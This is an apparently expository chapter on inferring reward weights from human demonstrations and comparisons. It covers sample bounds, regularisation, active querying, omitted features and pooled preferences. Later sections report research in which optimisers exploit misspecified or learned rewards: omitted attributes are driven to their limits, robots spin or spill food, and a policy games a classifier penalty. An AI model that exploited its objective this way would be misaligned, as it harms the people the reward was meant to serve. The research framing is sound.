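Take one feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let μ be its true average over everything the person might do, and f̄ its average over m independent demonstrations. Whenever f̄ exceeds μ by more than ε, the quantity exp(tm(f̄ − μ)) exceeds exp(tmε), for any positive number t. Its expectation therefore limits how often this can happen:

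P(f̄ − μ > ε) ≤ exp(−tmε) × E[ exp(tm(f̄ − μ)) ]

Because the demonstrations are independent, the expectation is a product of m equal factors. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that each factor is at most exp(t²/8) for a quantity between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most exp(mt²/8 − tmε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2mε²). The same bound holds for an average that is too low, so

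P(|f̄ − μ| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

With n features, the chance that at least one average is off by more than ε is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. This step is the union bound, and it gives 2n exp(−2mε²). Setting that equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Features | Largest error in any average | Demonstrations needed |
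|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.1 | 339 |
| 220 | 0.1 | 455 |
| 22 | 0.05 | 1,356 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 33,900 |

Using ten times as many features requires only a third more demonstrations, because the number required grows logarithmically with the number of features. Halving the error, however, requires four times as many demonstrations.

Ziebart and colleagues had 22 features and about 1,850 training trips from Pittsburgh, which would be enough to estimate every feature's average to within 0.043 if the trips were independent. But the trips came from 25 drivers with settled habits, so the real precision was probably lower. An error of 0.1 may also be larger than it looks, since it means two miles a trip for a feature that runs from 0 to 20 motorway miles.

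In other respects Hoeffding's bound is too cautious, because it has to cover even the most variable feature. For a single yes/no feature that occurs in 20% of trips, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% margin of 0.1 with about 60 trips, while Hoeffding's bound requires 185. In *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) prove a version that accounts for each feature's spread in the sample. They were mapping where North American birds live, and a species often has a hundred or fewer recorded sightings.

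### From averages to weights

Accurate feature averages are enough for a system that only has to earn as much reward as the demonstrator, but they don't guarantee accurate weights. Suppose a model has one yes/no feature, and the observed share of trips with that feature is one percentage point too high. This error moves the weight by 0.04 if the true share is 50%, but by 0.70 if the true share is 1%.

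For several features, let C be their covariance matrix under the fitted model. A small change Δw in the weights changes the expected features by CΔw, so an error Δf in the averages produces an error of about C⁻¹Δf in the weights. If the model is right, averages over m independent demonstrations have covariance C/m, and the errors in the weights have covariance

C⁻¹ (C/m) C⁻¹ = C⁻¹/m

The matrix mC is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. When a feature hardly varies among the options the person is likely to choose, its variance in C is small, so its weight is uncertain.

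In the logit model for two answers, the feature covariance is p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where d is the difference between their features and p is the probability of choosing the first. Suppose someone compares 25 pairs of answers that differ only in humour, and p is close to ½ for each pair. If the difference is always 2 points, the information is 25 × ¼ × 2² = 25, and the humour weight has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2. If the difference is always 0.2 points, the standard error is 2.

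Correlated features cause a similar problem. If two features have a correlation of 0.95 across the options, separating their weights takes about ten times as many demonstrations as it would if they were uncorrelated.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *The Missing Coefficients*, that the number of comparisons alone doesn't determine how uncertain the weights are. They start with 16 to 29 specialist copies of a small language model, each trained to score well on one measure. They infer a weight for each measure from a user's choices, then average the specialists' parameters using those weights.

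In simulations with 10 or 25 choices, the 90% intervals for the scaled weights contained the true values about 89% of the time. However, intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and reliable, so the choices had hardly narrowed down the weights.

On all three of Shen and colleagues' tasks, models merged using weights estimated from 10 choices beat an equal-weight merge. With 100 choices, they won 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. A rough idea of someone's priorities can evidently improve a model's answers long before anyone could state the weights with confidence. Language models playing the users judged the comparisons, except in a small test judged by one of the authors.

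### Choosing the next question

If some questions teach much more than others, a system can choose what to ask. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few base rewards, which a neural network learns in advance from many users' choices. A new user's answers then have to determine only the weights. After each answer, the system computes

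H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the questions so far, I is the identity matrix and λ comes from a penalty on large weights. It then looks for the pair of answers whose feature difference d has the largest dᵀH⁻¹d. This number measures how uncertain the system is about the difference in reward between the two answers.

Return to the person who compared an answer with 2 more points of humour and 2 fewer of detail, when the weights were 0.5 and 0.2. With λ at 0.1, these are some candidates for the next question:

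| Difference in humour | Difference in detail | Uncertainty, dᵀH⁻¹d | p(1 − p) | Plausible region shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 4.1 | 0.229 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 21 | 0.197 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 0.159 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 1.7 |

Repeating the first kind of question adds little information. The third pair tests whether the person likes both qualities or neither, which the first comparison could not show. The last column is √(1 + p(1 − p)dᵀH⁻¹d), the approximate factor by which a new answer reduces the area of the region of plausible weights.

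The last row shows a danger of choosing pairs by uncertainty alone. Its pair has by far the highest score, but if the current weights are even roughly right, almost everyone would choose the funnier and more detailed answer, so the system would learn little from that choice. Shenfeld and colleagues assume in their analysis that feature vectors have a length of at most 1, which limits the problem.

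In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. This reduction depends on having suitable pairs of answers to compare. They generate these pairs by steering a language model to write two answers that differ in the direction where the system's estimate of the user's preferences is least certain.

Two studies tested question selection on people. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The robot began one task without a clear objective about a laptop, and the other without a clear objective about a nearby person. In *CRED* (2026), participants compared a robot's paths over a table or across terrain. Both studies told participants what the robot should care about, so the researchers knew the right weights and could measure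 how well a method recovered them. This design can't show how consistently people answer when the preferences are their own. Even assigned preferences add noise, and *CRED* attributes a few outliers to participants who may not have followed the instructions.

### When a weight runs to infinity

For some small samples, the best-fitting reward weights are not finite. This happens with the driver who had routes with 0, 1 or 2 left turns and never turned left, whether we observe ten such trips or ten thousand.

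The obvious remedy is to let the model's average differ from the observed one. If the difference can be up to 0.1, the highest-entropy solution has an average of 0.1 left turns. The factor per turn, r, solves 1.9r² + 0.9r − 0.1 = 0, which gives r = 0.093 and a weight of −2.38. The model then predicts no turns on 91% of trips, one on 8% and two on 1%.

Hoeffding's bound suggests how much slack to allow. For this one feature, which runs from 0 to 2, and 95% confidence:

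| Trips, all without a left turn | Slack | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| 100 | 0.27 | −1.43 |
| 738 | 0.10 | −2.38 |

The behaviour is identical in every row, so the weight grows only because the amount of evidence does. With such a cautious rule, ten trips are too few to produce a large weight even if the driver detests left turns, so it is a mistake to read −0.21 as a mild dislike.

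### Slack is a penalty on weights

Allowing slack is equivalent to penalising large weights, a result that Dudík and colleagues credit to Kazama and Tsujii (2003). To see why, write Eⱼ for the model's expectation of feature j and replace each equality with two limits:

maximise H(p) subject to f̄ⱼ − εⱼ ≤ Eⱼ ≤ f̄ⱼ + εⱼ

Give the lower limit a multiplier uⱼ ≥ 0 and the upper limit a multiplier vⱼ ≥ 0. The objective becomes

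H(p) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Eⱼ − f̄ⱼ + εⱼ) + Σⱼ vⱼ(f̄ⱼ + εⱼ − Eⱼ)

With wⱼ = uⱼ − vⱼ, this is

H(p) + Σⱼ wⱼ(Eⱼ − f̄ⱼ) + Σⱼ εⱼ(uⱼ + vⱼ)

The distribution p appears only in the first two terms, exactly as in the original derivation, so the solution is still exponential. The maximum of those two terms is log Z(w) − w·f̄, or −ℓ(w), where ℓ is the average log-likelihood. The multipliers then take the values that make the total as small as possible. Lowering uⱼ and vⱼ by the same amount leaves wⱼ unchanged but reduces the last term, so one of the two must be zero and their sum is |wⱼ|. The remaining problem is to

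maximise ℓ(w) − Σⱼ εⱼ|wⱼ|

The slack on each average has become the price of each unit of weight.

The same reasoning leads to a guarantee about new behaviour. Let L(w) be the expected log loss on new behaviour from the same person. It differs from the loss on the sample, −ℓ(w), by w·(f̄ − μ). If every average is within ε of the truth, this difference is at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For the penalised solution ŵ and any other weights w,

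L(ŵ) ≤ −ℓ(ŵ) + ε‖ŵ‖₁ ≤ −ℓ(w) + ε‖w‖₁ ≤ L(w) + 2ε‖w‖₁

The middle step holds because ŵ minimises the penalised loss. So with 22 features and 339 demonstrations, we can be 95% confident that the fitted model is at most 0.2‖w‖₁ nats worse than the best exponential model. If the best model's absolute weights add up to 3, the fitted model may make new behaviour typically up to 1.8 times less probable than the best model does. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even if the person doesn't choose in the way the exponential formula describes.

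Language modellers also use a squared penalty, which Chen and Rosenfeld compared with other remedies for overfitting in a 2000 survey. The fit then maximises ℓ(w) − (λ/2)‖w‖², and at the solution the mismatch f̄ⱼ − Eⱼ equals λwⱼ. It therefore grows with the weight, whereas slack allows the same mismatch for any non-zero weight.

In Bayesian terms, the squared penalty is a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the absolute penalty is a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. A λ of 0.042 produces the same weight as a slack of 0.1 for the driver who never turns left, but the two penalties treat other drivers differently:

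| Observed left turns per trip | No penalty | Slack of 0.1 | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | −2.38 | −2.38 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | −0.64 | −0.77 |
| 0.95 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.07 |

With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, this λ corresponds to about 24 trips.

In the last row, the slack reduces the feature's weight to zero. At that weight, the model predicts an average of one left turn per trip, which is within 0.1 of the observed 0.95. A zero weight therefore means that the data don't justify a nonzero one, and the driver may still care about left turns.

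Dudík and colleagues' bounds are better for the absolute penalty when only a few of many features are relevant. As irrelevant features are added, the bound for the absolute penalty grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for a penalty on the Euclidean length of the weights can grow with the square root of the number of features. They add that the Euclidean penalty may do better in practice than its bound indicates.

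Both penalties depend on the units of the features. The weight per kilometre is 0.62 times the weight per mile, so the same penalty penalizes a model less if it measures distance in kilometres. Dudík and colleagues remove this dependence by setting each feature's slack in proportion to its sample standard deviation divided by √m.

A penalty can also worsen performance. Shen and colleagues use a prior that pulls towards equal weights. With 100 or fewer choices, their estimates varied less from sample to sample than unpenalised ones, which makes them easier to report to a user. But when simulated users compared outputs after 100 choices, the penalised models won only 28% of decided comparisons against the unpenalised fit for radiology summaries and 43% for stories.

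### Loss on new data

The gap between old and new data has an unusually simple pattern in language models. Chen (2009), in *Performance Prediction for Exponential Language Models*, fitted 218 models that predict the next word, letter or part of speech from the few before it. The training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 sentences. Chen, Rosenfeld's co-author, found that

test loss − training loss ≈ 0.938 × (sum of absolute weights) / (number of training events)

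where an event is one prediction and the loss is in nats. Predictions of test loss from this formula had a correlation of 0.9997 with the actual values and were off by 0.03 nats on average, or about 3% in perplexity. In the worst case they were off by 18%. Counting features instead of adding up their weights gave typical errors about twenty times as large.

The explanation starts with the term w·(f̄ − μ) in the guarantee above. Most features in these models record a particular sequence of words, and many sequences occur only once in the training text. Chen found that a feature with a positive weight occurs, on average, about 0.938 fewer times in an equal amount of new text than in the training text. Multiplying each weight by this shortfall and dividing by the number of events gives the formula, apart from a small contribution from the normalising constants. Hoeffding's bound allows each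 average to be off by an amount proportional to 1/√m, but the error for these rare features is far smaller, at about one occurrence in the whole text.

The value 0.938 also worked for 66 models that sort words into classes, but it isn't universal. It depends on the type and strength of the penalty, both of which Chen chose carefully.

Chen also cautions that the formula will not hold in general for features with continuous values. Measuring a road in half-miles instead of miles doubles the feature and its shortfall but halves its weight. The sum of absolute weights therefore falls, while the predictions and the real gap stay the same. A modeller with features such as motorway miles or a humour score can't use the 0.938 figure. It is safer to hold back some of the person's choices and measure the loss on them directly.

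### Twenty features and fifty choices

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such a model predicts choices it was not fitted to. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, is given a questionnaire with several possible answers to each question, but not anyone's choices, and proposes 20 features, such as humorous tone or use of technical jargon. A smaller model scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature, and the logit model then fits 20 weights to one user's choices.

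They tested it on two questionnaires. In one, ten fantasy characters each choose one of three actions in 129 situations. In the other, eight users with different tastes each choose one of four explanations for 100 questions. Half of the choices served for training, which left 64 per character and 50 per user. The rival was a full reward model, in which training adjusts every parameter of a small language model. Both used Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini:

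| | Characters, training | Characters, test | Explanations, training | Explanations, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weighted features | 75.3% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| Full reward model | 96.0% | 63.9% | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| Chance | 33.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The full reward model nearly memorised the training choices, and its accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower on new ones. With the weighted features, the drop was about 6 points. Thonet and colleagues put no penalty on the weights, but the fit stops after at most 500 steps, which limits how large the weights can grow. The short feature list prevents most of the overfitting that a penalty would otherwise have to prevent. Doubling the list to 40 features raised training accuracy but left test accuracy about the same.

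The features' advantage over the full reward model depends on which small model does the scoring. With Meta's Llama 3.2 in place of Phi-4-Mini, the features led by only 1.3 points for the characters and 0.1 for the explanations. They also require less computation. Fitting the weights for all eight users took 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the full reward models took 50 minutes on a data-centre graphics chip.

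One variant skipped the fitting and used the average feature scores of the chosen answers as the weights. Its accuracy fell to 42.8% for the characters and 38.9% for the explanations. If every available explanation is precise, the chosen ones will be too, so this variant gives precision a high weight even if the user doesn't care about it. Fitting avoids this mistake by comparing the chosen answer with the others on the list.

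GPT-4o simulated every user and made all of these choices. It also wrote the situations and answers and proposed the features, so the features may describe its choices better than they would describe a person's. The eight simulated users who chose explanations differed only in whether they preferred them simple or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. Thonet and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

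### Real people

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons and used them to personalise GPT-4o's answers for the last 15. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The base rewards came from simulated users, so the result shows that features learned from simulations can transfer to people. But it doesn't show how much of the preference came from matching individual tastes and how much from changes that most of the volunteers would have liked.

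*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes that separation in a much larger study. It analysed PRISM, a public collection in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening prompt. The study computed twelve features of each answer, including length, relevance to the prompt and use of lists, and estimated how much weight each participant gave them.

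People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length. But the median participant had only six conversations, which is too few to estimate each person's weights well. Personal information of any kind improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points over a model fitted to everyone, while making the shared model more flexible improved prediction by 1.11 points.

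This is less surprising given how little evidence each participant provided. The average participant rated 21 answers. Only differences within a conversation provide information about the features, which leaves about 15 independent contrasts for estimating twelve weights. The weights also varied by topic, with length counting for more in conversations about controversial topics.

With so little data, it makes sense to pull a person's weights towards the population's average instead of towards zero. Suppose people's weights on length have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and one person's own choices suggest −0.1 with a standard error of 0.6. If both distributions are Gaussian, the best estimate gives the person's own data a share of

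0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2

and comes to 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.38. The person may really prefer short answers, but the estimate stays close to everybody else's. Raising the share to one half would take four times as many choices. In this way stable differences between people can coexist with almost no gain from personalisation.

Chen and colleagues report a similar finding from PRISM-X, which brought back 530 of the same people two years later. Training a model on an individual's own choices worked only marginally better than training on everyone's.

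Neither study rules out personalisation from better-chosen questions. The PRISM participants rated whatever the models wrote, and nobody selected pairs of responses to reveal an uncertain weight. Participants' own requests were also informative. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. But such requests were uncommon. A rule-based search found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% for longer ones, though it missed many indirect requests.

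## What happens when a feature that matters is missing?

Suppose a driver dislikes unlit roads, with a weight of −2, and does not mind turns. The modeller records only turns. In the first town, the route with a turn is also the unlit one.

| | Turns | Unlit | Driver takes it | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town one, straight route | 0 | no | 88% | 88% |
| Town one, turning route | 1 | yes | 12% | 12% |
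| Town two, turning route | 1 | no | 88% | 12% |
| Town two, straight route | 0 | yes | 12% | 88% |

When fitted to town one, the model puts a weight of −2 on turns and reproduces the driver's choices exactly. Testing it on held-out trips from town one would not reveal the mistake, because its log loss there is 0.37 nats, the lowest any model could achieve. Its log loss in town two is 1.89 nats.

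More trips in town one can't help. If w₁ is the weight on turns and w₂ the weight on unlit roads, then

P(turning route in town one) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂)))

The choices in town one depend only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so even unlimited data from there would establish only that the sum is −2. The choice in town two depends on w₁ − w₂ instead. Adding lighting to the feature list doesn't solve the problem by itself, because weights of 0 and −2, −2 and 0, or −1 and −1 all fit town one equally well, yet they predict that the driver takes the lit route in town two 88%, 12% and 50% of the time, respectively. A squared penalty on the weights would select −1 and −1. The automatic feature search from language modelling would never add lighting, since its gain is zero once turns are in the model. A language model might well propose lighting as a feature, but the data from town one would still not determine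 lighting's weight.

Such a perfect overlap is rare. Suppose the straight route is always lit and the turning route is unlit at only half of the junctions. The driver turns 12% of the time at the dark junctions and 50% of the time at the others, which averages 31%, so the fitted weight on turns is −0.80. The model now fits badly, but the modeller could see this only by sorting the junctions by lighting, and nobody recorded the lighting.

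Omitting a feature distorts the other weights even when it is unrelated to the features that remain. Suppose the driver also dislikes turns, with a weight of −1, and the unlit route is the turning one on half the trips and the straight one on the rest. The driver then takes the turning route on 5% of trips when it is unlit and 73% when the straight route is unlit, or 39% overall. The fitted weight on turns is −0.45, less than half its true size, because the driver's reaction to darkness looks like inconsistency about turns.

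### From wrong predictions to wrong choices

A navigation system that maximises the fitted reward in town two sends the driver down the unlit road every time, for a reward of −2 a trip. Without the system, the driver averages −0.24. The damage is limited because there are only two routes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the case where an optimiser has much more freedom.

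In their model, a person values L attributes of the world. Utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits resources, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a lower limit. A designer gives a machine an objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. The machine keeps improving this objective until it approaches the best attainable value.

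If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower limit. If one were still above its limit, the machine could reduce it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective. This alone doesn't necessarily harm the person, who may care far more about the attributes in the objective.

The main theorem also requires that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete objective and any level u, however low, full optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without this condition the guarantee fails for some incomplete objectives.

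A small case satisfies the condition. Let U = −exp(−a) − exp(−b), with a + b ≤ 0, and let the objective contain only a. Starting from a = b = 0, where utility is −2 and cannot be improved, the machine raises a and lowers b:

| Lower limit on b | Final value of a | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| −3 | 3 | −20.1 |
| −10 | 10 | −22,026 |

The size of the loss therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall and on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost in resources. Their condition holds if utility U and cost C are each sums of one term per attribute, marginal costs stay above some positive number, and every sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. If utility were a + b under the same constraint, trading b for a would lose nothing and the theorem would not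 apply. A weighted sum of features has constant marginal utility, so its sensitivities fall towards zero only if each further unit of a feature costs more than the last.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the machine raises revenue and engagement quality together. Utility climbs from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then drops to 14.1 as diversity and well-being approach zero. It stops falling there because, under a limit on squares, a negative value would use up resources instead of freeing them. The example therefore shows utility rising and then falling, but not falling without limit.

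A person who watches closely could stop the recommender at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the objective also raise utility if the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the machine never wastes resources. At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for the other two attributes, and this difference disappears when all four reach 5. But the person has to monitor attributes that the objective omits. Requiring the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant also works in theory, but both methods require a complete list of those attributes, which nobody has.

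A slightly wrong weight can do similar damage even when no feature is missing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an objective that gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards what the person wants. Suppose the real goal gives a reward of 100 but is followed by 1,000 steps with no reward, and the objective mistakenly gives 5 per step for waiting at the instrumental goal. Waiting forever averages 5 per step, while pursuing the real goal averages about 0.1, so the best policy under this objective never reaches the real goal.

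### Accurate reward models that fail

Trained reward models can also predict choices well but guide behaviour poorly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted neural-network rewards to 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program made the comparisons using a known true reward, and the networks received all the information that reward depended on. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

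| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing policies scored higher than the successful ones under the learned rewards (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task), so weak policy training doesn't explain the failures.

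Feeding failed in much the same way as town one. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth carried almost the same information as the absolute distance. The network learned to assign higher reward to a lower signed distance, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success, so the learned reward put a small positive weight on speed. That weight had a large effect once optimisation pushed speed far outside the range in the data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

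In a separate feeding test, Tien and colleagues removed the food particles from the reward model's inputs. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, also without the food particles in its inputs, so the missing feature was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task. The reward model gave extra weight to the distance from the mouth, and to a joint angle and two motor commands that had no bearing on the true reward.

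High accuracy on new comparisons did not reliably lead to good behaviour. With noisy preferences, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy but not the feeding policy, because the distance that misled the feeding model was itself relevant. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch, although the network already had all the information needed to compute it.

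They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data, but this made performance worse. A classifier estimated the penalty, and the policy found ways to exploit the classifier. This is evidence against that penalty, but it doesn't rule out the simpler one that keeps a language model close to its starting point.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects these failures with an older one from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on it could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. They had the true reward throughout training, so a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a policy will pursue the right goal in new surroundings.

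### When the missing variable is the person

Pooling many people's choices also leaves something out. If person i has weights wᵢ and the population's average weights are w̄, then

wᵢ·f(x) = w̄·f(x) + (wᵢ − w̄)·f(x)

A single set of weights for everybody omits the last term. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a simple example of the effect this can have. People choose between an option and an alternative that everyone values at 0. The option is worth +1 to 70% of them and −M to the other 30%.

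| M | People choosing the option | Reward from the pooled fit | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | +0.37 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 52.6% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −29.3 |

The minority already almost never choose the option, so their dislike of it can grow without limit and hardly change the data. For linear rewards and normally distributed feature differences, Aouad and colleagues prove that the pooled weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of the individual weights. Each person counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), the variance of their choices, where p is their probability of choosing a given option. People with strong preferences choose more predictably, so they count least.

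No analysis of anonymous choices can fully correct this, because a population in which everyone values the option at about +0.05 would produce the same 51.2%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons do not in general determine the average reward. Like the fit to the Paris descriptions, direct preference optimisation gives a ranking that depends on which alternatives the developer sampled, even with infinite data.

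A little information about who made which choice helps. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to the usual loss that works when each person makes two comparisons. When every type of person judges every pair of options, they find a loss that would eventually lead to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no such loss can use the others. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources.

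Aouad and colleagues instead change the objective used to fit the weights. Their sign estimator ignores probabilities and chooses the weights for which people most often picked the answer with the higher reward. This gives up feature matching, which comes from the log loss. The estimator works if individual values are spread symmetrically around the average. Then the population's choices split evenly between two answers with equal average value, and otherwise the majority picks the answer with the higher average value. With enough variety among the comparisons, these majority choices determine the direction of the average weights.

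The 70/30 population isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake on it as the pooled fit, because 51.2% is still a majority. The method also needs a lot of data. Its proven error bound shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated personas based on real people's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over another for 43,834 pairs. They fitted a weight vector to each persona, using 2,880 features from inside another language model, and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth. With 200,000 sampled choices, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for the standard fit and 41° for the sign estimator, where 90°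 would mean no relation. Disagreement with the population's average preference fell from 12–13% of pairs with the standard fit to about 8% with the sign estimator.

The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the improvement doesn't depend on it holding exactly. A rival method that sorted people into two groups beat the standard fit but not the sign estimator, and it did worse with three or five groups. An error of 41° is still large for anyone who wants to read the weights as a population's priorities. The preferences also came from a language model imitating the interviewees.

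### Noticing that no weights fit

If a feature is missing, a person's behaviour may fit poorly with every set of weights. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this as a test for missing features. The method restricts the weights w to length 1 and estimates them together with β, which measures how consistent the person is. If β is low for every w, the robot can ask for clarification or disregard what the person did.

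With turns as the only feature, w can only be +1 or −1. If the data contained equal numbers of trips from both towns, the driver would turn half the time and β would be zero, which would be a clear warning. With data from town one alone, the fit gives w = −1 and β = 2, the same values as for a driver who really disliked turns. Checking for a low β therefore misses an omitted feature when a recorded one can stand in for it, which is also when the fitted weight is most misleading. A low β is also ambiguous, since a careless driver would produce one even if the feature list were complete.

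Bobu and colleagues found both kinds of error with a real robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee, and the robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for all weights, as intended. But when the arm started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and one of them led the robot to conclude with high confidence that it should avoid the laptop. Its confidence was lower when it learned from all 12 demonstrations together, because others had passed close to the laptop.

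A false alarm involved a feature the robot did have, closeness to the table. The robot measured it by summing the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path went straight down and stayed low. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked poorly explained, although all 12 together led to the right weights.

For physical corrections, the robot has to judge quickly. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

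β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Take k = 7 and λ = 1, and let the person's push have a squared size of 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 1, β̂ is 0.39, and most of the person's effort presumably went into something the robot doesn't record.

In a study with another 12 people, this estimate significantly reduced the robot's mistakes when participants corrected something outside its feature list, and made no significant difference otherwise. The estimate keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson from a correction, but a robot without a feature for the cup's angle still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

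### Teaching a new feature

The robot could then ask for the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues have the person demonstrate it with a "feature trace", guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a safe distance. A small neural network learns the feature by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of positions along the trace, with the earlier position in each pair scoring higher. Extra pairs encourage the network to give all starting points the same value, and likewise all end points. Ten traces of 39 positions provide 7,500 pairs in total. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the correction it couldn't explain to update the weights.

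In three tasks with one missing feature each, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than a maximum-entropy method that fitted a neural-network reward to as many complete demonstrations as there were traces. It did so with fewer recorded positions, because the traces were shorter than the demonstrations. However, the true reward was a weighted sum of a few features, which suits a method that learns one feature at a time. Twelve people also taught features in a simulator, and the results were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Nearly all were young men with a technical background. The researchers also told them which feature to teach, whereas someone who only feels uneasy about a robot may not know what to demonstrate. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to learning from demonstrations, where the person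 has to teach every feature separately before demonstrating the task.

Traces can be ambiguous too. Moving the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from a cup beside the laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this arrangement in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, and none of their models learned from robot movements alone that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then replayed the robot's motion unchanged but moved the laptop. One model, which used each object's type and its position relative to the robot's hand, learned approximately the right feature. Two others, which had to work out the relations between objects for themselves, marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the earlier feature-trace method still couldn't identify the laptop. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is unknown how other people would use the method.

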